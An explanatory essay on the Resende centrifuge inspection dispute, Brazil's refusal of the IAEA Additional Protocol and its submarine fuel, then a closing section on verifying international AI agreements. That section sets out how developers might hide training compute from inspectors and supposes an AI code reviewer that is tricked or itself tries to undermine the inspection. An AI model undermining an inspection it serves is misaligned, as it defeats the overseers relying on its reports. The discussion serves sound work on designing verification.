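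At ABACC's request, an Argentine laboratory developed a new way to sample uranium hexafluoride. It traps the gas in small pellets of aluminium oxide, where inspectors had previously collected it in glass-like ampoules. The pellets hold less material, produce less waste and are safer to transport because the sample is solid. Technicians at the Brazilian navy's technology centre helped to test the method. ABACC and the IAEA also measured the same cylinders with their own instruments to check how closely their results agreed. The covers at Resende make inspectors depend on measuring what goes in and out, so this work matters more to the arrangement than anything they might see through a gap in the panels.

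### What "it has worked" can mean

The compromise has worked in the basic sense that both sides kept to it. Inspectors have visited Resende for two decades, and Brazil has run its plant without uncovering the centrifuges or provoking another such public quarrel. This is a considerable achievement, given that the government and the agency had been briefing the press against each other.

A stricter meaning is that the inspectors did everything they had planned to do. The IAEA sets yearly goals for each plant, and ABACC reported that every plant in Brazil and Argentina met them for 2005. That is evidence more about the inspections than about the operators. Resende seems to have met its goals in a year when it had no unannounced inspections, which suggests that the goals were lighter for a plant just starting up than for an established one.

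For other countries, the most important test of the compromise is whether Brazil has diverted nuclear material. ABACC reported in each of the three years that it had found no sign of diversion in Brazil or Argentina. The IAEA's annual safeguards statement puts Brazil in the group of countries that have a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. For that group, the agency concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It extends that conclusion to all nuclear material only for some of the countries that have accepted the protocol.

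How far a clean conclusion should reassure outsiders depends on how likely inspectors were to catch cheating. Suppose a cheating country would divert uranium every year, and inspectors would have the same independent chance *d* of noticing each time. After *n* years without an alarm, the odds that the country was cheating would fall to (1 − *d*)ⁿ of their starting value. With a 50% chance of detection each year, twenty clean years would cut the odds by a factor of about a million. With a 20% chance, the odds would fall to about one eighty-seventh of their starting value, and with a 5% chance, they would still be more than a third of it.

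The public doesn't know *d* for Resende because the IAEA does not publish its approach or the details of its inspections. The value must also vary with the kind of cheating. Inspectors have a high chance of noticing a large theft of declared uranium because a material balance works well at a plant this small. Their chance of noticing a secret uranium supply behind the panels depends on the photographs, the neutron measurements and the frequency of surprise visits, all of which are confidential. Twenty years without reported cheating are therefore strong evidence that Brazil has not diverted declared uranium, but weaker evidence that it has not enriched undeclared uranium.

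Secrecy itself doesn't make the conclusions unreliable. Two agencies inspect the plant, one of them run jointly by Brazil and Argentina, so a false conclusion would require either both to miss a diversion or one to stay silent about it. The IAEA has also reported bad news about other countries. But outsiders cannot check the agencies' work, so they have to trust the agencies.

One disagreement surfaced after the settlement. In its 2006 report, ABACC noted that the IAEA was proposing new checks on the design of plants in both countries. ABACC thought these went beyond the Quadripartite Agreement and told the IAEA so. The proposals did not concern Resende in particular, but the centrifuge dispute had also been about how far inspectors may go to verify a design. The two agencies had agreed on an answer for that plant but evidently had not settled the general question.

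### Did Resende set a precedent?

The main fear in 2004 was that Iran would demand the same treatment. Palmer and Milhollin argued in *Science* that if Brazil went ahead, the IAEA would have no legal basis under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to deny Iran the same terms. Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, had written in June that the handling of Brazil "could prove to be one of the keys" to the Iranian problem, according to NotiEn. He wanted Washington to make both countries the same offer and state the consequences of refusing it.

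These arguments combined two possible precedents. Iran might cite Brazil to claim a right to enrich uranium, or to claim a right to hide its centrifuges. Palmer and Milhollin's legal point applies more naturally to the right to enrich, and it turned out to be too simple. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, after years of hidden nuclear work. In July 2006, two months after Brazil inaugurated Resende, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching. Both countries are under the same treaty, but Iran had been found non-compliant and Brazil had not. That difference was enough for the Board and the Council to treat them differently.

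Iran's conduct gives little support to the critics on the question of covering centrifuges. For years the IAEA's reports on the Iranian plant at Natanz gave the number of centrifuges installed and often their model, which inspectors could hardly have reported if Iran had put the machines behind panels as Brazil did. Iran did restrict inspectors severely in other ways. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and in March 2007 it withdrew its agreement to provide early information about new plants. It presented both steps as responses to the Board's and the Security Council's actions against it, a justification that did not depend on Brazil's example.

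Countries negotiate inspection arrangements in confidence, so an Iranian or other diplomat could still have mentioned Resende in a meeting without leaving any public trace. Few countries could have imitated Brazil, because in 2004 only about a dozen were known to have an enrichment plant. The precedent could therefore go unused for a long time, and that would not show it was harmless.

In Brazil's own case, the IAEA's earlier acceptance of covers at Aramar gave Brazil an argument and probably made the eventual compromise easier to reach, but it didn't oblige the agency to accept the same terms at Resende. Another country that cited Resende as a precedent would presumably face the same kind of negotiation, and the IAEA could point out that it had not let even Brazil rely on perimeter measurements alone.

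Urenco's staff are allowed to cover sensitive equipment before an inspection, but the covers at Resende are permanent and hide the centrifuges themselves. This exemption for Brazil weakened the principle of equal terms behind the 1983 rules, and Urenco could reasonably have asked for panels of its own. It had little reason to, because the casings of its centrifuges don't reveal much.

The IAEA's 2019 guide for designers accepts covers only as a fallback, which falls short of offering every operator the terms Brazil obtained. If the critics of 2004 were right about a precedent, it has been limited to letting an operator hide a machine when inspectors can still follow the pipes.

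## Why has Brazil refused the Additional Protocol?

The Resende settlement let inspectors check one declared plant, but it did not help them find undeclared plants, which is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. Brazil has not accepted the protocol, although the model text lets a state shield commercial secrets much as Brazil did with its panels. Its governments have mostly defended the refusal by pointing instead to the nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm, the protocol's voluntary status and the checks that ABACC already makes. The navy also wants to protect its submarine, and Brazil and the IAEA are still discussing how to inspect the submarine's fuel.

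### Looking for what nobody declared

Governments agreed on the model protocol in 1997 after inspections failed in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no ordinary reason to enter those buildings, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

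In principle the Quadripartite Agreement covers undeclared material too, since Brazil accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. If the IAEA doubts that a declaration is complete, it can request a special inspection, but doing so comes close to an accusation. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a routine way to ask the same questions.

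The Additional Protocol first requires a longer declaration. Under Article 2 of the model text, a state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its plans for the next ten years and any government-backed research on the fuel cycle, even research that uses no uranium. It must also declare where certain equipment is made, including centrifuge rotor tubes and assembled centrifuges. Brazil does not have to declare a rotor workshop under the Quadripartite Agreement, because the workshop handles no uranium.

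Articles 4 and 5 then widen access. Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They may visit a declared workshop or laboratory to settle a question about the declaration, and they may ask to take environmental samples at any other place in the country. If a state cannot let them into a workshop or one of these other places, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them by other means, such as letting them take samples next door. The IAEA may not use these powers to check everything "mechanistically or systematically".

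The protocol expanded where IAEA inspectors could take swipe samples. They could already take them at places they were allowed to enter, as they did at Resende in 2004 without a protocol. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, and during that time inspectors took samples at sites that Iran had never declared. They found man-made uranium particles at three of them, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). Even a perfect material balance at Iran's declared plants would not have revealed these particles.

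By May 2023, 135 non-nuclear-weapon states had brought a protocol into force. India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had their own versions, which made 141. For 2022 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 of the countries with a protocol. A protocol does not lead to that conclusion automatically, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 60. Brazil was one of 46 countries with a full safeguards agreement but no protocol.

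### A text that already protects secrets

Under Article 7 of the model protocol, a state can ask for managed access, and the IAEA must then agree to arrangements that protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information" or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. Staff at the site might cover a machine, switch off a screen or lead inspectors along a chosen route. The arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give "credible assurance" that nobody is hiding nuclear material or activities there.

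The Additional Protocol would have helped Brazil in one respect in 2004. Unlike the Quadripartite Agreement, it comes close to giving an owner the right to cover a centrifuge, as long as inspectors can still answer their question (Article 7). Accepting the protocol would probably not have exposed any part of the Resende machines that the settlement kept hidden.

Other parts of the protocol are more troublesome for a government with secrets. Managed access covers visits, but the state must first make a declaration, from which the IAEA would learn where Brazil's rotors are made and on what scale. Given the navy's history of secret imports and foreign refusals, a list of its workshops would be sensitive even if no inspector visited one. Article 7 also lets a state identify in advance the places where it may want managed access, but doing so would in effect show the IAEA where its secrets are.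 The agency has to keep all this confidential, so Brazil's objection depends on how much it trusts the agency's staff.

Visits to a workshop would also be harder to manage than visits to the plant. At Resende the machines stay in place inside their casings, and Brazil and the agencies took about two years to settle what inspectors would see. In a workshop, anyone walking past an uncased rotor on a bench can see its length, diameter and bearing fittings, and staff would have a day, or perhaps two hours, to decide what to cover. The protocol does not specify who decides whether an arrangement leaves inspectors with enough for "credible assurance". Brazil and the IAEA spent most of 2004 disagreeing about a similar question.

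Brazil seems to have wanted more than the managed access that every country gets by signing the model text. Squassoni and Fite report Brazilian comments that any protocol Brazil signed would include both a managed-access provision and a national security exclusion like those in the American one. The exclusion lets the United States keep activities of direct national security significance out of its protocol altogether. The IAEA's Board expects states without nuclear weapons to accept every measure in the model, while nuclear-weapon states may choose which ones to take on.

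So Brazil was asking for a privilege that the Model Additional Protocol reserves for nuclear-armed countries. If the request was serious, Brazil wanted to keep inspectors out of some naval sites, and covering the equipment inside would not have been enough. The request also explains some of the resentment, because a Brazilian officer could fairly ask why the American navy's secrets deserved an exemption and his did not.

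### Waiting for the nuclear powers

The government gave a different reason in its National Defence Strategy of December 2008. It said Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament, which it called the treaty's central premise.

The argument rests on the bargain in the NPT, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and the five that kept them promised, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Brazil's report to the 2015 review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), attributes the country's decision to join in 1998 to the easing of tensions after the cold war and the stronger review process that the treaty's members had adopted in 1995. On this view, Brazil accepted the restrictions when the five seemed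 ready to keep their promise, and it owes nothing extra while they fall short.

Brazil repeated the argument at the 2026 review conference in New York. In a statement of 1 May, Brazil (2026) complained of a "deficit of implementation" in the commitments that the nuclear-weapon states had made in 2000 and 2010, and noted that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired. Four days later, in the committee on non-proliferation, Brazil (2026) argued that nobody could meaningfully pursue non-proliferation separately from disarmament.

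Critics can hardly deny the facts about disarmament, but they can reply that Brazil's condition has no measurable end. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, less than two years after Brazil published its strategy, and agreed to cut their deployed weapons. Brazil did not accept the protocol in response or state how much further they would have to go, so in practice its condition works like a plain refusal.

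Most of Brazil's allies on disarmament have accepted the protocol, which also weakens Brazil's case. Brazil belongs to the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that has pressed the nuclear powers to disarm since 1998. Four members, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, have protocols in force, and only Egypt and Brazil do not. South Africa had built nuclear weapons before giving them up. These four evidently do not think that accepting the protocol's inspections weakens their demands for disarmament.

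A defender of Brazil could answer that refusal is one of the few ways a country without nuclear weapons can put pressure on those that have them. But the pressure has produced no visible result since 2008, and refusal also denies Argentina and Brazil's other neighbours an assurance that there is no secret plant in Brazil. They would gain at least as much from that assurance as Washington would.

A report on IAEA matters in the Brazilian senate's records states a second condition, that every country should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement before those that already have one are asked to accept new compulsory measures. This condition does have a threshold, and the world has nearly reached it, since by May 2023 only four non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT still lacked such an agreement. The report also recommends that Brazil act to stop the IAEA from adopting procedures that could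 damage national interests, which suggests that universal coverage was not the main concern.

### Voluntary, but encouraged

Brazil is right on the law, because Article III of the NPT requires a safeguards agreement but no treaty obliges a state to add a protocol. In May 2026, Brazil described protocols as "voluntary, sovereign instruments" that others cannot make a condition for exercising treaty rights, citing the IAEA General Conference's resolutions and the final document of the 2010 review conference.

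The 2010 document does describe a protocol as each state's sovereign decision, but the members, including Brazil, also used it to encourage every state without a protocol to bring one into force as soon as possible. The two passages are part of the same compromise, and Brazil quotes only the one that supports its position. Brazil's freedom to decide also doesn't explain why it has refused. At the 2026 conference, Portugal asked governments to recognise a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol as "the modern verification standard", which is a claim about good practice rather than the law.

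Brazilians who dislike that standard often see it as a way for the strong to supervise the weak. The Rio Times, an English-language newspaper in Brazil, reports that the country has resisted protocols because it considers them a form of guardianship by the atomic powers, and the paper links this view to the centrifuge dispute. Brazil and Argentina both rejected the protocol, although Costa finds, in a University of Brasília dissertation on their nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008, that from the 2000s onwards Brazil prioritized technological autonomy and international status while Argentina looked for foreign markets.

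Status probably explains more of Brazil's conduct than its formal statements suggest. Brazil already admits inspectors to its naval sites, which it claims are the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards (Brazil, 2022). A government that believes it has gone further than the great powers can see a request for still more access as an insult, whatever the inspectors would find.

### Two inspectorates, one list of sites

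Brazil's most practical argument is that it already receives more scrutiny than most countries. According to Squassoni and Fite, a Brazilian diplomat told the newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* in May 2004 that the protocol's measures were unnecessary in "an open democratic society" with a strong record of compliance. The 2022 paper puts more weight on ABACC. In it, Brazil describes two complementary layers of inspection and says that Brazil and Argentina are among the most inspected countries.

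Openness is a safeguard, since a secret plant needs workers, suppliers and money, and journalists or prosecutors might notice. But if José Luiz Santana, the former head of CNEN, was right that the military kept working towards a bomb until 1990, five years of civilian rule had not stopped it. Brazilian democracy has had 35 more years to become established since then, so the argument that openness protects against a secret programme is stronger now than it was then.

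The claim about two layers depends on which sites the second agency inspects. Suppose each agency, working independently, has a 90% chance of noticing a diversion at a declared plant. The chance that at least one notices is then 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. At a hidden site that neither agency visits, each agency's chance is close to zero, so the combined chance is too. Inspecting the same list of sites more often does not show whether the list is complete. Even the 99% is too high, because ABACC and the IAEA carry out most of their unannounced inspections together and share equipment, so they could miss the same thing for the same reason.

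Without the protocol, the IAEA can still look for hidden sites by studying satellite pictures, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. But it has no routine way to visit a site it suspects.

People close to ABACC do not dispute this. Marzo, who argues for regional inspectorates, writes that the protocol gave safeguards the added goal of confirming that a country has declared all its nuclear material and facilities. *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026), on ABACC's website, gives the same account of why the IAEA proposed the protocol. Brazil's statement in New York cites the IAEA's consistent finding that nobody has diverted "declared nuclear material", but critics object that this finding covers only what Brazil has declared.

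Marzo makes a fairer complaint, that the IAEA duplicates work that regional inspectorates already do well. About 37% of its safeguards spending in 2023 went to countries under ABACC or its European counterpart, Euratom. He says the agency convened an expert group in 1999 on giving regional findings more weight, but never acted on its proposals. He may be right that the IAEA could save money by relying more on ABACC at declared plants, but this would not give either agency the right to visit undeclared ones. Euratom's members have both a regional inspectorate and the protocol, so the two systems can coexist.

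### The exporters' exception

ABACC did win formal recognition from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting countries that agrees on common conditions for nuclear sales. After President Bush proposed in 2004 to keep enrichment technology from countries that did not already have it, the group spent seven years arguing over a rule.

In June 2011 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that a supplier should sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. "Pending this", a country could qualify if it was carrying out suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement for nuclear accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board. Euratom's members already had protocols, so the exception in effect covered only Brazil and Argentina.

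Brazilian officials can cite the rule as evidence that the exporters accept ABACC in place of the protocol. But the NSG decides by consensus, and Brazil and Argentina are both members, so they could have blocked any rule that shut them out. The wording therefore reflects their bargaining position at least as much as a technical judgement about ABACC. The word "pending" also implies that the members expected the two countries to adopt the protocol eventually, though they set no date.

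The exception has modest practical value. It covers sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, not ordinary sales of reactor fuel, and Brazil already has its own centrifuge. Another part of the 2011 rules is more relevant to the dispute over the panels. In it, the members asked suppliers to sell enrichment plants in a form that the buyer cannot copy, which means keeping the centrifuge's workings from the customer. The suppliers thus accepted that hiding a centrifuge could help to prevent the spread of weapons, an argument Brazil could have used in 2004.

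### Fuel for a submarine

The protocol matters most today because of the navy's submarine. Brazil would be the first country without nuclear weapons to build a nuclear-powered submarine, and the fuel will spend years where inspectors cannot easily reach it. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows for this through "special procedures", which Brazil has to arrange with the IAEA. Ordinary safeguards resume once the material is no longer used for propulsion.

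According to *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), a report by the IAEA's director general to its Board, Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks. The government sent its first proposal in May 2022. In the paper it published that August, Brazil described the procedures as customised verification measures that would let the IAEA conclude that nobody had diverted the fuel, while protecting the submarine's technology and operating details. ABACC would record the total quantity and composition of the uranium in use. Spent fuel would go into a storage pool and then into dry storage, where it would return to normal safeguards.

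With submarine fuel, as at Resende, inspectors would measure what goes into and comes out of a secret process without seeing the process itself. But at Resende they can draw up a material balance every year, whereas a submarine core may stay in place for years before anyone can measure it again. Until then, the IAEA would depend on its earlier measurements and on any seals or records that Brazil allowed.

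Brazil argues that the submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will carry conventional weapons and burn low-enriched uranium. The choice of fuel is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gonçalves said the submarine needed uranium enriched to 18 or 19%, just below the 20% limit for low-enriched uranium. If the navy still plans to use 19% fuel, 169 kilograms of that uranium and about 270 separative work units would be enough to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, with tails at 5%. Starting from natural uranium would take about 5,400 units. Resende's first stage could do 270 units in five days, based on the Wisconsin Project's figure for its capacity. Someone would first have to turn the fuel back into hexafluoride gas. Fresh fuel needs only ordinary chemistry for this, but spent fuel needs a heavily shielded reprocessing plant, which Brazil says it does not have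 and does not plan to build.

The uranium would still have to go to a cascade. Inspectors watch the cascades at Resende and Aramar, so a country that meant to cheat would want a hidden one. The IAEA's powers over hidden sites are weakest in countries without the protocol. This is the best argument for linking the submarine to the protocol, and it does not require anyone to look at the reactor.

According to the Brazilian defence site Defesa Aérea & Naval, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said publicly in 2024 that Brazil would get the agency's endorsement to operate the submarine only if it gave up its historic resistance to detailed inspections. The Rio Times thinks an Additional Protocol will "almost certainly" be necessary. Brazil rejected such a requirement in its 2022 paper, arguing that a state's right to use nuclear material for propulsion does not depend on having signed a protocol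 and creates no duty to sign one.

Brazil has the stronger legal argument. Article 13 contains no such condition and gives the IAEA no power to approve the submarine itself. The agency's agreement still matters in practice, because the fuel remains under ordinary safeguards until the two sides conclude an arrangement, and nobody has ever put a clause of this kind into effect. If the agency believes it cannot reach a sound conclusion without wider access, it can decline to sign or report its doubts to the Board, where other governments would take up the question.

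Those governments are already watching because Australia plans to obtain nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain under the AUKUS partnership. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, China objects that the IAEA's secretariat has no authority to settle the matter with the three countries alone, and that all member states should negotiate the terms and the Board approve them. Brazil's interests on this point are similar to Australia's. According to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, Australia's delegation defended every member's right to hold confidential talks with the secretariat when the Board discussed Brazil's programme.

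Australia would receive weapon-grade uranium, which Brazil does not intend to use, but Australia has an Additional Protocol and no enrichment plant. In *A latência nuclear, o Protocolo Adicional e o submarino convencionalmente armado*, published in the journal of Brazil's naval war college, Moura and Alves (2024) identify Brazil's nuclear latency, its ability to make weapon material fairly quickly if it chose to, as one of the conditions that distinguish it from Australia. A country with that ability has more to gain from showing that it has no hidden plant.

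### The position in 2026

Brazil has not changed its position. In March 2026 Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear development, told BBC News Brasil that he opposed signing a protocol, which people at the IAEA had recommended as a way to conclude the talks. He said that anything that compromises Brazil's defence cannot be negotiated. According to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), which carried the interview, the talks had no deadline.

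The talks have nevertheless continued. The committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement met in Buenos Aires on 17 October 2025 (ENULA, *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace*, 2025). A month later, Japan told the IAEA's Board that technical discussions had accelerated and that the agency was regularly verifying the design of the facilities (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, 2025). In the same speech, Japan supported pairing comprehensive safeguards agreements with additional protocols. Brazil reported further progress in May 2026, including visits by senior officials of both inspectorates.

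The review conference that month could have raised the expected standard, as Portugal had asked, but it ended without an agreed text. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the conference's president gave up on a draft that disarmament advocates already thought weak. The 2010 document that Brazil relies on is therefore still the last one a review conference adopted by consensus.

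Argentina may be more open to outside pressure. Its government wants to sign a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before the end of 2026, because the present one expires in October 2027, according to El Litoral's *El Gobierno prepara la firma sobre un acuerdo de cooperación nuclear*. American law does not require an Additional Protocol for such an agreement, but Washington could ask Argentina to accept one. If Argentina did, Brazil would find it much harder to argue that ABACC, whose only other member is Argentina, makes the protocol unnecessary.

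President Lula, back in office since 2023, shows no sign of wanting to go first. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행* reports that on a visit to Aramar in August 2026 he promised money for the submarine and said that a country of Brazil's size could not live its whole life with its head bowed. He also thought the submarine would help put Brazil on a par with the members of the UN Security Council. Three months earlier, his government had cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget.

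Lack of money keeps delaying the submarine, which the navy now expects in 2038, 13 years late, according to Petrov (2026), *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*. But Brazil and the IAEA need an arrangement for the prototype reactor's fuel by about 2031, because Rabello wants that reactor, on land at Iperó, to be running within five years, and Article 13 applies to prototypes as well as submarines.

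## Could AI inspectors check a rule while the secrets stay covered?

Brazil and the IAEA could settle their dispute because the treaties regulated uranium, while Brazil wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium without knowing how a centrifuge works. A cylinder of uranium enriched to 4% holds the same material whether magnets support the centrifuge's rotor at one end or at both. Checking the uranium without learning about the design was hardest for undeclared feed, because the amount the plant could enrich depended on the hidden machines.

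Inspectors could check only some AI rules without seeing a company's secrets. Developers make an AI model from data (the text and other material it learns from), algorithms (the methods and code that turn the data into a model) and compute (the calculation done by specialised chips in large data centres). Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies guard their weights, code and training data, but their chips are less secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a company reveals less by declaring which chips it owns than by declaring what it does with them.

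The table applies this to three rules that governments might agree on.

| Rule | Evidence an inspector needs | Is the evidence itself secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | How many chips ran, how fast, for how long, how efficiently and for which model | Mostly not for the chips and the time, but often for the rest |
| A ban on a kind of training | The training code, and sometimes the data | Yes |
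| A limit on what a model can do | How the model behaves in tests, and proof that it is the model in use | Not for simple tests, but thorough ones need access to the weights |

No international agreement yet sends inspectors into AI data centres, so the research consists mostly of proposals. It borrows heavily from nuclear inspections, but Resende seems to be missing from it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the obstacles to checking rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those governments had overcome in nuclear arms control. He noted that states had accepted inspectors near sensitive equipment. Brazil also let inspectors near its centrifuges, but used panels to keep them from seeing the machines. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes precedents from the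 Chemical Weapons Convention and American nuclear power stations but doesn't mention Brazil. Any lesson for AI from Resende is therefore an inference from the case itself, not a finding of these researchers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, which fits Resende well. The trade-off is severe when an inspection reveals sensitive facts unrelated to the rule. It disappears if inspectors learn only whether the owner complies.

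### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a cap as a test case, partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to the model's risk. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have also drafted a treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI.

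The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can do in a second, the number of seconds, and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run them for 30 days at 35% utilisation:

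10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 × 0.35 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

If the cap were 10²⁵, this run would be legal by a small margin. It would exceed the cap at 39% utilisation, or if it ran for 34 days.

Inspectors could find several of these numbers without learning any secrets. They can count the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, a person walking through a data centre would see what an inspector comes to check, namely the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, and would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. If the developer bought the chips, their speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. The rule would have to specify the precision of the arithmetic, because many chips do about twice as many operations a second with shorter numbers. Power meters and cameras could show when the machines were busy.

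Utilisation is harder, because it depends on the developer's software. Good engineers can get far more computation out of the same chips, and how they do it is a trade secret. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation for a given job as an open research question. Without that figure, inspectors can only calculate what the chips would have done at full speed. In the example this is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than two and a half times the cap, so they could not tell whether the developer had broken it. They could be sure that a run on these chips was legal only if it lasted less than about 11.6 days.

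Inspectors would also have to work out the total for each model. A data centre may train several models in a month while also answering users' questions (inference). A developer could train one model across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that this loses little efficiency. A cheat might then split a forbidden run into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues suggest checking small jobs at random. If inspectors examined 1% of the jobs, they would have a better than 99.9% chance of examining at least one of the thousand. But they would have to recognise it as part of a larger run, which would probably require knowing what the code was doing.

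### Undeclared work on declared chips

Compute accounting is the closest thing AI has to a material balance. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors check that the register is true, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. At 35% utilisation, each chip in the example does about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run that reaches the cap takes about 7.9 million chip-hours. The 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors would have to account for at least 91% of those to rule out a hidden run of that size. As at an enrichment plant, the same percentage error can hide more at a larger site. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours, and by early 2025 the leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

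Baker and colleagues distinguish between undeclared use of declared chips and chips at undeclared sites. The first resembles feeding undeclared uranium into the centrifuges at Resende, and the second a hidden enrichment plant.

Brazil could have hidden spare capacity for undeclared feed by understating what its centrifuges could do, and a developer could hide spare computing capacity by understating its utilisation. If it declared that its 10,000 chips worked at 35% all year when better software let them reach 40%, every declared job would finish early. The developer could then fill the spare time with 1.6 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, more than one and a half times the cap, without leaving any unexplained hours in the register.

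Inspectors could catch this by re-running a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they give the declared results and how long they should take. Inspectors would need the code and data to do this. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, a developer's declarations would include model weights, training data, records of use and training code, but technology would keep the inspectors from reading them. At Resende, inspectors could check a declared cylinder by weighing it and taking a sample, but checking a declared computation thoroughly means repeating part of it.

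Hidden AI work is also easier to move in and out of a site than hidden uranium, which is shipped by the tonne in steel cylinders. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk or can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record evidence of all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would do roughly what cameras do at Resende's feed and withdrawal station, but inspectors would also have to watch the doors, since someone could carry a disk out by hand.

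A more physical approach is closer to what the inspectors did at Resende. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, while a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else. The group could serve users but could not join efficiently in a large training run. By itself, it would need about seven years to reach 10²⁵ operations at 35% utilisation.

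Inspectors could check the links by looking at cables and monitoring the site, without reading any code. Of the proposals, this is the most like tracing the pipes around a covered centrifuge, though this comparison rests on the Resende case alone. It would suit data centres declared as inference-only, because elsewhere it would hamper permitted training along with forbidden training. It would also become less effective if researchers found ways to train models with less communication, and Scher suggests that a treaty might have to restrict research on such methods.

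None of this helps with data centres that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding them. He and Thiergart would also track the chips from the factory, because only a few companies can make them, a bottleneck that uranium lacks. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture.

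### A ban on a kind of training

Suppose governments ban a particular training method because they think it produces dangerous models. An inspector would have to find out which method a developer used, and that is one of the things the developer most wants to hide. Chips, cables and electricity bills may look the same whether the method is permitted or banned. If the treaties had regulated the bearing in Brazil's centrifuge, inspectors would have faced the same problem. They could not have checked compliance by measuring uranium and would have had to open a machine.

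Scher lists 28 ways to check such rules but takes no position on which research to ban. For companies that have declared themselves, he favours having an AI system review all their code, experiment records and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it found a breach. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system was good enough at the job, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not itself trying to undermine the inspection. They would also have to be sure that it saw all the relevant code, because a company could comply with every request and still keep a second set of code elsewhere.

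Scher mentions a possible ban on training a model on data that is more than 5% computer code, meant to limit the model's usefulness for AI research. To check this, inspectors would need to know what data the model was trained on, and methods of proving that a particular model was trained on particular data are not yet ready for use.

The small scale of much of the research makes matters worse. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than the computing power of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At 35% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the example could do that many operations in less than five minutes. Inspectors could not detect this by accounting for chip-hours, and somebody could do the same work in an office with no inspectors.

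Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a forbidden method later, when the developer tries it at scale. The developer has to do so because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If the large data centres are under inspection, a review of the code for every big training run could find the method. It would miss only a project that does everything in secret, from the first experiment to the final run. But the developer would have to reveal the code to the reviewer, whether that is a person or a machine.

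A ban on all new training above a certain size would be easier to check than a ban on one method, because inspectors could use the chips and their connections as evidence. Governments that want to keep code hidden from inspectors may therefore have to choose a broader rule than the danger requires.

### A limit on what a model can do
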